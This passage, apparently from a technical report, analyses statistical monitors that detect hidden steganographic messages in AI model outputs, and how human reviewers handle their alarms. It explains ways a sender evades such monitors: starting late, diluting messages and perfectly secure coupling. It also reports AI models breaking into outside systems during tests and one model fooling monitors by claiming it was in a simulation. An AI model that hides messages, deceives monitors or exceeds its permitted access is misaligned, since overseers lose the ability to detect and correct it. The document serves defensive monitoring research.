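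Whether the monitor caught the sender with the seed depended on the model as well as the leak rate. It always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, after a median of 85 responses, but never caught one of 0.030 from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Even with an honest server, about 1.7 per cent of tokens failed to match on the two models where the monitor did badly, compared with about 0.5 per cent on the other two, so a sender's mismatches stood out less. The two models with more mismatches both have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues rightly say that four models are too few to show that the design is the cause.

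The undetected leak from Qwen3-30B-A3B amounted to about 265 bytes over 250 responses. That is enough for a password or an encryption key. A terabyte of weights is another matter, because at that rate it would take about 260 years even if all ten million of the invented service's daily outputs carried data. (These are estimates of capacity, since the researchers didn't measure how much a receiver recovered.)

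### The comparison with a single-token alarm

The researchers also tried an alarm that goes off at the first token that the check by Rinberg and colleagues classes as dangerous. It went off on 98 per cent of clean streams for Llama and on all of them for the other three models, because honest sampling occasionally picks an unlikely token that the replay doesn't reproduce. It never went off on the sender without the seed, whose mismatches were all among the model's likelier tokens. The check classes those as suspicious rather than dangerous.

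The experiment is a striking demonstration of the effect of repeated testing, but the single-token alarm is a weak baseline. Rinberg and colleagues left the operator to decide how to combine tokens over time, and the later researchers chose the rule of stopping at the first dangerous one. That rule predictably failed on clean streams, because if even 5 per cent of honest responses contain a dangerous token, a stream of 250 responses will almost certainly include one. A fairer baseline would have counted suspicious tokens over the whole stream and compared the count with honest traffic. Such a count might well have caught the sender without the seed, so the experiment shows the benefit of pooling more clearly than the benefit of e-processes over other ways of pooling.

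### How firm the one per cent guarantee is

The 1,000 clean streams support the guarantee less than 1,000 independent streams would, because the researchers made them by drawing repeatedly from the same 250 honest responses. If those responses happened to produce little evidence of steganography, all 1,000 streams would too. There were at most four independent clean streams, one per model. With no false alarms in four streams, the false-alarm probability could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. More reassuringly, the evidence on clean responses in their recorded order never rose above about 1.2, far below the 200 needed for an alarm. The guarantee rests on the mathematical proof, so its reliability depends on whether real traffic meets the proof's assumptions.

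The small calibration sample makes the monitor less sensitive. If an event never occurs in 125 honest responses, its upper bound is still about 5.6 per cent, because all seven bounds must hold at once with 99.5 per cent confidence. A sender who raises the rate of that event from zero to 5 per cent stays below the bound, and betting on it will never yield an alarm, however many responses arrive. Larger increases can be detected, but detection takes longer. For example, if a sender raises an event's rate from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent, the evidence for that event under the best fixed bet would reach 200 after about six responses using the true clean rate, but after about 44 using a bound of 5.6 per cent. With 10,000 honest responses and no events, the bound would fall to 0.07 per cent. More calibration data might improve detection considerably, although it wouldn't help much with events that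 are common in honest traffic.

The proof also assumes that the prompts, the model, the hardware and the software stay the same as during calibration. If the clean rate of the event in the worked example rose from 5 to 12 per cent after a software update, the bet would start to make money on innocent traffic and typically reach 200 after about 350 responses. Ville's inequality would then no longer limit the chance of a false alarm, because the odds would no longer be fair. In the experiment, the server handled one request at a time. A commercial server handles many at once, so its honest mismatches may vary much more from hour to hour.

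Even with a stable server, the guarantee holds for the average mix of prompts, not for every user. Longer responses have more chances to contain a mismatch. If an event occurs in 5 per cent of honest 200-token responses, and every token is equally likely to cause it, it occurs in about 23 per cent of honest 1,000-token responses. A user who always asks for long answers would therefore look more suspicious than the sender in the worked example. The experiment used a server's mixed traffic, where long and short answers average out. A monitor for individual accounts would have to be calibrated separately for different response lengths.

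The experiment also did not include a sender who starts late or uses only some of the responses. In the streams with hidden data, the server was compromised from the first response to the last. A late start can delay the bets, because the size of each bet depends on the event's average rate since monitoring began, and a long clean history holds that average down. If an event has a clean rate of 5 per cent, a bound of 10 per cent and a rate of 20 per cent once the sender starts, then after 1,000 clean responses it would take about 500 compromised ones before the average exceeded the bound and the monitor placed a bet.

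### Watching 10,000 accounts

One e-process with a threshold of 200 has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the invented service ran one for each of its 10,000 accounts, it could expect up to 50 false alarms over their lifetime. As with ordinary tests, the Bonferroni correction applies, which here means multiplying the threshold by the number of accounts. The table uses the worked bet, with event rates of 5 per cent for clean responses and 20 per cent for stego ones.

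| Threshold for each account | Most false alarms to expect, ever | Responses needed if all are stego |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 66 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.005 | 104 |

The threshold rises 10,000-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the number of responses less than triples, because the evidence multiplies with every response.

This correction accounts only for false alarms from the bets, not for errors in calibration. If all the accounts share one set of calibration bounds and a bound is too low, many clean accounts could trigger alarms together. A stricter threshold delays those alarms but doesn't prevent them. A service that wanted an overall limit of 1 per cent would still have to reserve part of it for the chance that calibration fails, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues did.

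Dilution is a bigger obstacle than the number of accounts. In the guilty account, only one output in ten carries a message, so the event would occur in 6.5 per cent of its outputs instead of 20 per cent. Even with the best bet for that rate, the evidence would need about 4,200 outputs, or more than four days, to reach 10,000.

The monitor can do better by betting on the scores themselves, because a yes-or-no event discards most of their detail. Let z be the account's total for the day in standard deviations. It averages 0 for clean accounts and about 3.16 for the guilty one. The best bet multiplies the money each day by

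e^(3.16z − 5).

With a threshold of 10,000, this catches the guilty account 9 per cent of the time within one day, 57 per cent within two days and 86 per cent within three. The earlier test at the end of a fixed period did better, catching it 29, 77 and 96 per cent of the time. But that test allowed one false alarm each time the monitor ran it, whereas the e-processes allow at most one on average, however long monitoring continues.

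These figures assume that the messages begin on the first day and that the monitor knows the size of the shift. Each clean day typically divides the bet's money by e⁵, or about 148. If a sender waits a month before starting, the account's evidence would take roughly another month just to return to 1. CUSUM avoids this by resetting. With the worked bet and a threshold of ten million, it would raise an alarm after about 115 stego responses, whenever they began. *E-detectors* (2022) builds a version of CUSUM from e-processes. This version guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms without requiring independent data or an exactly known distribution of clean scores. For accounts that stay open for years, such a method seems more suitable than an e-process that starts once and runs forever, even though it gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms.

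The base rate matters here too. If one account in 10,000 is guilty, an evidence value of 200 raises the odds that a given account is guilty to only about 1 to 50, and a value of 10,000 makes them roughly even. This calculation assumes that the evidence value is a true likelihood ratio.

### Detecting a watermark token by token

Researchers have also used e-processes to recognise a model's text by its watermark. The main example in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) is a scheme in which a secret key produces a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for every possible token at each step. The model tends to pick tokens with high numbers. Anyone with the key can look up the number Y of each token in a text. In text without the watermark, Y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

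The test multiplies its evidence at every token by

1 − λ + λ(−ln(1 − Y)).

Without a watermark, −ln(1 − Y) averages 1, so the factor also averages 1. With λ at 0.2, a token with Y = 0.9 multiplies the evidence by 1.26, and one with Y = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.94. The program sets λ using the earlier tokens. A second e-process uses them to estimate the whole betting function, and Su and colleagues recommend averaging the two e-processes.

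They compared these tests with four that add up a score over a text of fixed length, checking every test after each token on simulated text and text from the small model OPT-1.3B. They report that the false-alarm rate of the fixed-length tests "quickly explodes", while that of the e-processes stayed within its limit. Some fixed-length tests missed fewer watermarks at a given text length, which was an expected drawback of being able to stop at any time, but in some settings the averaged e-process did better than all of them. It was also less affected by stretches where the model had almost no choice of token, which add noise to a summed score. All the tests needed longer texts when the researchers simulated human editing by replacing 10 to 50 per cent of the later values of Y with random numbers.

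Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, simplify the computation. With a fixed λ, their evidence after t tokens is

(1 − λ)^t × e^(λS),

where S is the sum of −ln(1 − Y) so far. The program needs to store only a running value instead of the whole history, which would matter to a service with thousands of tests running at once.

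Detecting a watermark is easier than detecting an unknown sender's messages because the detector has the key. The key fixes the distribution of Y in unmarked text, whatever the text's subject or style, so the detector doesn't have to estimate a clean rate, and changes in traffic affect the test far less.

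## Reviewing alarms without exhausting the reviewers

With a threshold of 2.33 on single outputs, the invented service has about 100,000 alarms a day, of which nine are true. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the service would need 8,333 hours of review a day, or about 1,040 reviewers working eight-hour days. Each reviewer would come across a true alarm about once every 113 working days.

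It is more practical for the people running the monitor to estimate how many alarms their reviewers can examine well, then set the threshold so that the monitor raises about that many.

### Setting the threshold from the reviewers' time

Ten reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm can handle 960 a day. To keep alarms within that limit, the threshold for single outputs must rise to about 3.73. The monitor then catches one hidden message every three days, during which the reviewers examine nearly 3,000 false alarms.

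The review budget is much more effective when reviewers use account totals. Suppose examining an account properly takes an hour. The table shows how the budget affects the chance of catching the guilty account from one day's outputs.

| Reviewers | Accounts examined per day | Threshold in standard deviations | Chance of catching the guilty account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, for an hour | 1 | 3.72 | 29% |
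| One, all day | 8 | 3.16 | 50% |
| Ten | 80 | 2.41 | 77% |
| Fifty | 400 | 1.75 | 92% |

Hiring nine more reviewers raises the chance from 50 to 77 per cent. Pooling two days of outputs would raise it to 91 per cent with the same eight alarms per round of tests. Waiting is therefore cheaper than hiring, if the service can tolerate another day of hidden messages.

The budget also needs some slack. If the monitor raises eight false alarms a day on average, it will raise twelve or more on about one day in nine by chance. If reviewers rush on those days, the extra alarms can do more harm than good. Suppose a reviewer given an hour recognises the guilty account 80 per cent of the time. At eight alarms a day, the monitor has about a 50 per cent chance of flagging that account, so the chance that it is both flagged and recognised is about 40 per cent. Lowering the threshold to double the number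 of alarms raises the chance of a flag to 58 per cent, but leaves half an hour for each account. If the reviewer then recognises the guilty account only half the time, the overall chance falls to 29 per cent. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if recognition stays above about 69 per cent.

*READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an AI agent's cases a company must send to a person to reach a required level of reliability. The result can depend heavily on the assumed quality of review. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90 to 80 per cent raised the share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points on average. At the lower rate, 311 of the 496 policies examined sent every case to a person. A company would have to measure the success rate of its own reviewers.

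Some organisations fix the detection rate first and accept the resulting workload. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes a classifier that finds relevant news articles for Insecurity Insight, a humanitarian group. The group initially asked for it to catch at least 85 per cent of relevant articles. The developers ran it beside the existing system for two weeks, then compared recall, precision and the expected number of articles per week at different thresholds. In the invented service, the same requirement would produce about 168 false alarms a day at the account level, enough work for 21 reviewers, and more than five million a day at the level of single outputs.

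### What alarm fatigue covers

Alarm fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and response after many false alarms. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites an international standard for medical alarms that describes it as desensitisation with several causes. These causes need different remedies.

Reviewers may stop believing the alarms. If one in 11,000 is true, a reviewer who dismisses all of them unread is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help for long, because dismissing alarms is a sensible response when almost all of them are false. Raising the share of alarms that are true would give reviewers a reason to look.

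A reviewer who does look can still miss a message because messages are rare. After hundreds of clean texts, people tend to stop searching sooner or require stronger evidence before they report anything. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers' attention can also lapse during long, monotonous work.

A lack of time is enough to explain overload. Someone who has time for 96 alarms can't examine 5,000, however alert they are and however much they trust the monitor. Greater precision reduces overload only if there are also fewer alarms.

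### Security analysts

The people who review a monitor's alarms are most like the staff of a security operations centre, who examine alarms about possible attacks on computer networks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven such centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. Some large companies received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. If analysts had to examine every alert, they would have less than six seconds for each, so software first filters and combines the alerts.

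The 99 per cent in the title comes from one lead analyst's description of the alarms at their centre. One survey participant reported a similar proportion, about one real threat in 100 alerts, but another considered one alert in four legitimate.

The interviews also showed that "false positive" covers two different things. Sometimes nothing relevant has happened. More often, according to the analysts, the tool has correctly found what it was looking for, but the cause is innocent, which they called a benign trigger. In one example, a detector looked for the words "drop table", which occur in a common attack on databases. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm.

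A text monitor will raise two kinds of false alarm. An innocent account may have a high total one day by chance, and its total the next day will probably be normal. A user who likes acrostics, or who writes only about organic chemistry, may set off the alarm every day. Reviewers should record which kind they found, because more data will clear the first account but not the second.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited analysts through senior managers, mostly at security firms, and asked for their opinions without measuring how many attacks they missed. They cite an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Benign triggers may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, since an analyst may not count them as false positives. The study by Alahmadi and colleagues is good evidence that many analysts find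 alarms burdensome, but it can't show how much detection suffers as a result.

People have sometimes ignored true alarms. In 2013, a detector at the American retailer Target found the malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the new tool, but a single case isn't enough to establish that.

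*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested twelve employees of one security centre on real alarms from their own workplace. Their decisions were correct 83 per cent of the time, but they could rarely give a correct justification. A manager who reads only the analysts' explanations would therefore have trouble telling sound decisions from lucky ones.

### Hospital alarms

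Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue for longer. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites 237 deaths that the US Food and Drug Administration linked to neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. Such counts don't show whether the staff distrusted the alarms or had too many to answer.

Reported false alarm rates vary widely. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of alarms from patient monitors were false, and reports 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study with more than 900 alarms per patient per day, of which 71 per cent were valid and 15 per cent false, and another in which only 17 per cent of alarms were properly triggered.

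Differing definitions probably account for much of this spread. An alarm for low blood oxygen can be accurate and still require no action, because the level recovers within seconds. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23 per cent of intensive-care alarms are useful by the stricter test of whether anyone needed to intervene. A service that publishes a false-alarm rate for its monitor should likewise explain whether an innocent acrostic counts as a false alarm.

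### Searching for rare targets

Laboratory experiments can measure misses directly because the experimenter knows where the targets are. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1 per cent of bags instead of 50 per cent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when these appear in at most 10 per cent of images.

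People are also more likely to miss rare targets when they are searching for common ones at the same time. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which twelve people looked for particular objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. When both kinds of target were equally common, error rates were 9 per cent for the particular objects and 23 per cent for the categories. Making the particular objects four times as common widened the gap, and people missed 5 per cent of them and 37.5 per cent of the category targets. A reviewer who mostly finds invisible characters may similarly overlook an unusual pattern of words.

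Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target, which is called a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines studies of such shifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on tests of 60 people with targets in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials. The cause matters in practice because breaks might reduce mind wandering but wouldn't necessarily change how much evidence a reviewer demands.

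Older research on vigilance is less relevant, because it used brief signals that an inattentive observer would miss. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. A text also stays in view, so an unsure reviewer can reread it.

### Messages that a reviewer can't see

None of these studies involved hidden messages in text. Their results should apply best to clumsy messages that a reviewer could in principle spot, such as a string of code characters or odd capital letters. The share of alarms in the review queue that are true depends on the threshold. With account alarms set at 3.16 standard deviations, about one in 17 is true, which is within the range the search experiments covered. With single-output alarms, only one in 11,000 is true, and we can infer little from the experiments about how badly reviewers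 would do.

Even alert reviewers would not make the single-output alarms useful. The annotators in the *TrojanStego* experiment judged about 80 per cent of texts correctly. Suppose reviewers in the invented service recognised 80 per cent of stego texts and wrongly suspected 20 per cent of clean ones. From the day's 100,000 alarms, they would mark about 20,000 texts as suspicious, of which seven would contain a message.

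If a skilful sender leaves no visible trace, even the most attentive reviewer can only guess. Reviewers can still be overloaded by alarms and come to distrust them, and these problems may be worse than in a hospital, where a nurse can check the patient and learn at once whether the alarm was right. Someone reading a text for an invisible message may never find out, and so can't learn from mistakes. The review therefore has to consist of further tests, with people reading only for clues they can see.

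### What AI developers report

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes how the company reviews alarms about its own models' behaviour. These alarms concern harmful actions rather than hidden messages, but the arithmetic is similar. A supervising model checked the actions of employees' coding agents, covering at least a tenth of code edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of employees. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, a third step summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

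So the researcher read roughly one full transcript for every 500 alarms. Reading all 10,000 at five minutes each would occupy about 21 people full-time. The time saved depends on the filter, which Anthropic says it had not evaluated. Anthropic had tested the supervising model, which caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks. If the filter kept 90 per cent of true alarms and the researcher recognised 90 per cent of those, the whole process would catch about 74 per cent of such attacks.

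According to the same report, employees usually have to approve an agent's command if it isn't on their list of permitted ones. Anthropic considers this check weak even against simple disguises. It thinks this is probably because reviews almost never turn up anything malicious, so people approve commands with little caution. This is the company's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from the search experiments.

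By August 2026, cases reaching human reviewers had risen to about 50 a week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report. The monitors covered all of one kind of traffic, between 0.2 and 25 per cent of several others, and 0.02 per cent of the rest. Sampling limits the workload, but sampling individual outputs weakens a pooled test. If the invented service scored a random tenth of all outputs, the guilty account's distance from the clean average would fall from 3.2 standard deviations to 1. Scoring every output from a random tenth of accounts would keep the distance at 3.2 for the selected accounts but leave the others unwatched that day.

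Anthropic ran a much larger search later in 2026, after its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This simple scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed about 96,000 working days to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A staged search suits this problem because internet access leaves recognisable traces. A simple first scan for hidden messages would have no comparable traces to look for unless the sender used a crude method.

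### A second test

The most obvious way to save reviewers' time is to run a second test on everything the first one flags. The benefit depends on whether the two tests make their mistakes on the same texts.

Suppose the first test wrongly flags 80 clean accounts a day and catches the guilty one 77 per cent of the time, and the second test has the same error rates. If their errors are independent, using both tests leaves an average of 0.64 false alarms a day. Both tests catch the guilty account on 60 per cent of days, so about half the remaining alarms are true. But some false alarms may come from users whose unusual subjects or habits set off both tests. The table shows how quickly these shared false alarms remove the benefit of the second test, assuming that the tests' misses remain independent.

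| False alarms that come from users who set off both tests | False alarms left per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1 in 15 |
| 50% | 40 | 1 in 68 |
| All | 80 | 1 in 135 |

With the first test alone, about one alarm in 104 is true. If the two tests share half the false alarms, adding the second test improves this only to one in 68. If they share all of them, adding the second test lowers the proportion of true alarms, because it discards some true alarms and no false ones.

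Two scores based on token probabilities are likely to share many errors, since an unusual subject raises both. Replay uses different evidence and should share fewer errors with either score, but it can expose only a sender who interferes with the server's computation. The operators can measure the overlap by running both tests on traffic they believe to be clean and counting how often they flag the same account. Multiplying the two false-positive rates without this check would greatly underestimate how often both tests flag a clean account.

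### Other ways to reduce the work

Presenting one alarm per account spares reviewers from opening the same case repeatedly and lets them see patterns across outputs. But bundling alone would still put nearly all 10,000 accounts in the queue, because at a threshold of 2.33 a clean account collects about ten single-output alarms a day. The guilty account would collect about 18. The monitor therefore has to test each account's total or count and pass on only the unusual accounts. The reviewer then has a longer case to examine, with no indication of which outputs carry the message.

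Ranking the cases keeps the workload constant, because reviewers start at the top and stop when their time runs out. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ranking as a way to find transcripts in which an AI agent had wrongly claimed to finish a task. A simple classifier based on word frequencies placed 51 per cent of these failures in the top 5 per cent of transcripts and 72 per cent in the top 10 per cent. A much larger model used as a judge placed only 6 and 13 per cent there, hardly better than a random order.

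Half the transcripts in the classifier's top 10 per cent were false alarms, which implies that about 7 per cent of all transcripts were failures. If only one in 10,000 had been a failure, as with guilty accounts in the invented service, a detector with the same error rates would have raised more than 700 false alarms for every true one. A fixed quota also hides changes in the failure rate from reviewers, because their queue is full every day. The system needs to record which accounts reviewers have cleared, or the same harmless quirks will keep returning to the top of the queue.

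Waiting for another signal reduces false alarms but delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a security team should wait before acting when intruders are rare. The best policy was hard to put into practice, so the paper also derives a simpler one that considers only the near future. In simulations, the simpler policy did better than acting after a fixed number of signals or following a rule based on Bayes' theorem.

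In the invented service, requiring an account to exceed the threshold of 2.41 on two days in a row would reduce false alarms from 80 to 0.64 a day and catch the guilty account 60 per cent of the time. Adding the two days' scores together, with a threshold set to give the same number of false alarms, would catch it 74 per cent of the time, because a high score on one day can make up for a middling one on the other. Both methods give the sender an extra day and still flag innocent users whose habits produce high scores day after day.

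A service can also slip test cases with known hidden messages into the queue. This makes targets less rare and shows whether reviewers are still finding them. The evidence that adding test cases improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions seven remedies from earlier work. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Rewarding reviewers for finding a target may be another option, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that such rewards weakened the low-prevalence effect.

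Seeded cases are more clearly useful for measurement. If reviewers find 24 of 30 seeded messages, their detection rate is probably between 61 and 92 per cent. At an hour each, the 30 cases would take one reviewer nearly four days. The result applies only to senders who hide messages in ways similar to those used in the seeds. People can't spot some hidden messages by eye, so seeds of that kind should go through the whole procedure, including any later statistical tests.

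Another model can review the alarms without fatigue, and it can read millions of transcripts. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined such a reviewer in a system that looks for malicious instructions in an agent's input. The model reviewed 1,628 suspicious cases, escalated 1,492 and suggested allowing 93. The system's rules did not let it clear a case, so all 93 stayed in review. If the system had followed the model's suggestions, false positives would have fallen from 178 to 121, but misses would have risen from 182 to 215. In real traffic, where attacks are usually much rarer than in a test set, the same model would clear many more false alarms for each attack it let through.

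A model reviewer can be persuaded to dismiss a true alarm. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that the judge was more likely to believe a task was complete when the agent said so, whether or not it was. Anthropic found a more serious example when it tested new monitors on the transcripts of three of its four incidents. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package while claiming that it was in a simulation. The monitors that read the model's reasoning accepted the claim and would have missed the incident, though they caught the others. A reviewing model that sees only scores and test results would be harder to persuade, but it would also lack context that might clear an innocent user.

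### Following up a statistical alarm

Suppose an account's total is 3.4 standard deviations above the clean average, and its texts look ordinary. The reviewer can start by collecting more outputs. At a threshold of 3.16, the service has about eight false account alarms a day and catches the guilty account on half of all days. If the reviewer then tests each flagged account on its next three days of outputs, the guilty account exceeds the second threshold 99 per cent of the time, while a clean account flagged by chance exceeds it 0.1 per cent of the time. About 98 per cent of the confirmed alarms would then be true.

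The follow-up test must leave out the day that caused the alarm. The monitor selected that day because its total was high, so including it would bias the new test against accounts that were flagged by chance. If the reviewer pooled all four days and kept the same threshold, about 6 per cent of these accounts would exceed the threshold, instead of 0.1 per cent.

Checking more outputs won't clear a user with an innocent quirk. If four of the eight daily false alarms come from such users, and their quirks are strong enough to persist in the additional outputs, only about one confirmed alarm in nine is true. The reviewer needs clean controls, which are texts that resemble the account's outputs but can't contain the suspected message. If a chemist's outputs and the controls both score 0.1 above average, the subject matter explains the alarm.

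Controls add noise. With one control for each of the guilty account's 1,000 outputs, the difference between the two totals is 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 if the average were known exactly. With ten controls per output, it is 3.0. This requires generating 10,000 texts for one suspicious account, a small number for a service that produces ten million a day.

Which follow-up is possible depends on the suspected sender.

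| Suspected sender | Replay | Source of clean controls |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised server | Shows tokens that the seed doesn't explain | Trusted server with the same prompts |
| User who tells the model to hide a message | Reproduces the message, so the output passes | Same prompts without the suspicious instructions |
| Attacker who altered the model | Passes if the verifier uses the altered weights | Unaltered version, if one exists |
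| The model itself | Reproduces the message, so the output passes | No source that is certain to be clean |

When reviewers suspect the user, they may learn more from the prompts than from the outputs. A reviewer can easily spot a request to start each sentence with a certain letter, then rerun the prompt without it to see whether the scores fall. Anthropic's researchers did something similar with incident transcripts, restarting the model from chosen points and changing the evidence in front of it to see whether it acted differently. One model had called off its attack after realising that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns, so the original transcript had made it look more cautious than it was. Reviewers can likewise use repeated runs to check whether a model regularly produces an odd pattern or did so only once by chance.

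Follow-up is possible only if the service has kept the necessary records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting that disabled the filters on contractors' conversations also stopped the system from logging flags for nearly a year, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it still had. The classifier flagged 62, excluding deliberate tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. A monitor for hidden messages should keep prompts, outputs, seeds and scores, including those of unflagged accounts, which may be needed as controls. Keeping these records reduces users' privacy, more so the longer the follow-up period.

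The service also has to decide what to do while the tests are running. A temporary measure, such as rewording the account's outputs, requires less certainty than suspending the account. In its first investigation of the security tests, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July 2026 and halted all such tests the same day, although it had found only signs of possible internet access. It identified three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic could act before it was sure because stopping its own tests harmed no customer.

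Reviewers should record an alarm as unresolved if every available test fails to settle it. Counting such alarms as false could make the monitor look less precise than it is and would teach reviewers to distrust it, while counting them as true would be unfair to users who may simply write in an unusual way.

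## What a monitor misses and what the absence of alarms shows

A monitor may raise no alarms because there are no hidden messages or because it can't detect them. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how often the monitor would detect a sender if there were one. That depends on how much stego outputs differ from clean ones, and with some hiding methods they don't differ at all.

### How much evidence an output contains

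The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the evidence that a stego output provides on average. If a clean output takes the form x with probability p(x), and a stego output does so with probability q(x), the divergence is

D = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, measured in nats. Each nat typically multiplies the odds of guilt by e, about 2.7.

Suppose a model normally writes "fast" 30 per cent of the time and "quick" otherwise, while a simple hiding method uses each word half the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7), or about 0.087 nats for each such choice. If the model normally wrote "fast" 49 per cent of the time, the divergence would be about 0.0002 nats, and at 50 per cent it would be zero.

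Divergences add up across independent outputs. To catch nearly every sender with a false-positive rate of f, the monitor therefore needs about

ln(1/f) / D

outputs. For a rate of one in a million, ln(1/f) is 13.8, so at 0.001 nats per output the monitor needs about 14,000 outputs. In the word example, it needs about 160 choices if "fast" rises from 30 to 50 per cent, and 69,000 if it rises from 49 to 50. At zero divergence, no number is enough.

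The 14,000 is a guide, because the exact number depends on the detection rate. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, uses a theorem that limits every possible test. A test with detection rate d and false-positive rate f must satisfy

d ln(d/f) + (1 − d) ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)) ≤ nD.

At 0.001 nats, any test needs at least 6,200 outputs to catch half the senders. A monitor that adds up normally distributed scores needs about 11,300 to catch half and 18,200 to catch 90 per cent. No detector can need fewer outputs than the theorem's limit, because turning an output into a score can lose evidence but can't add any.

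Dilution weakens the evidence more than one might expect. In the invented service, a stego output carries 0.5 nats of evidence. But because the monitor doesn't know which tenth of the guilty account's outputs are stego, the average falls to about 0.0073 nats per output, roughly 70 times less. The best possible test would still need only about 1,900 outputs, or two days' worth, for a false-positive rate of one in a million.

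### Perfectly secure steganography

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats detection as a choice between two distributions and measures a hiding method's security by the divergence between them. A method is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. The sender is then exactly as likely as an innocent source to produce any given text, so a test of the text alone can't do better than chance.

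Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it follows a coupling. This is a table of joint probabilities for the secret bits and the words. Its rows must add up to the probabilities of the bits and its columns to the model's own probabilities for the words. For the model that writes "fast" 30 per cent of the time, one such table is:

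| | "quick" | "fast" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Secret bit is 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

For a 0, the sender always writes "quick". For a 1, the sender writes "fast" 60 per cent of the time and "quick" otherwise, so "fast" still appears 30 per cent of the time. However, the receiver learns less from each word. "Fast" must mean 1, but "quick" only makes 0 more likely, by 5 to 2, so the receiver needs later words to determine the bit. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that a perfectly secure method carries the most data when the table has the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means that each word leaves as little doubt about the bits as possible.

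The method was tested by sending random 80-bit strings through the language model GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured divergence was no larger than rounding error would explain, while three earlier methods had divergences many orders of magnitude higher. If the divergence were 10⁻¹⁶ nats per token, about the precision of the numbers used in the tests, a monitor would need about 10¹⁷ tokens to detect the hidden messages.

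*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) accepts that the method preserves the model's probabilities but criticises it for errors in the received bits and for heavy computation. The errors seem minor, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found fewer than one per million bits at the setting they used. The computation can be a bigger problem, because the version that hid the most data took about ten times as long as GPT-2 itself.

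The guarantee depends on two assumptions that a monitor can sometimes break. One is that the text reaches the receiver unchanged, so rewriting it may destroy the message even though no test can find it. The other is that the sender knows the exact distribution of clean objects. Ker asked whether this was realistic for photographs, and how anyone could know that a real method was perfect. It is much more realistic for model outputs, since anyone who runs the model can see every token's probability. But the clean traffic must also come from that model, with the same settings. Text that perfectly matched GPT-2's output would still stand out among e-mails written by people. Ker also pointed out that objects in a sequence may depend on one another, so a method that matches the clean distribution for each response separately could still be detectable if, for example, it answered a repeated prompt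 identically when normal sampling would produce different answers.

### Evidence from outside the text

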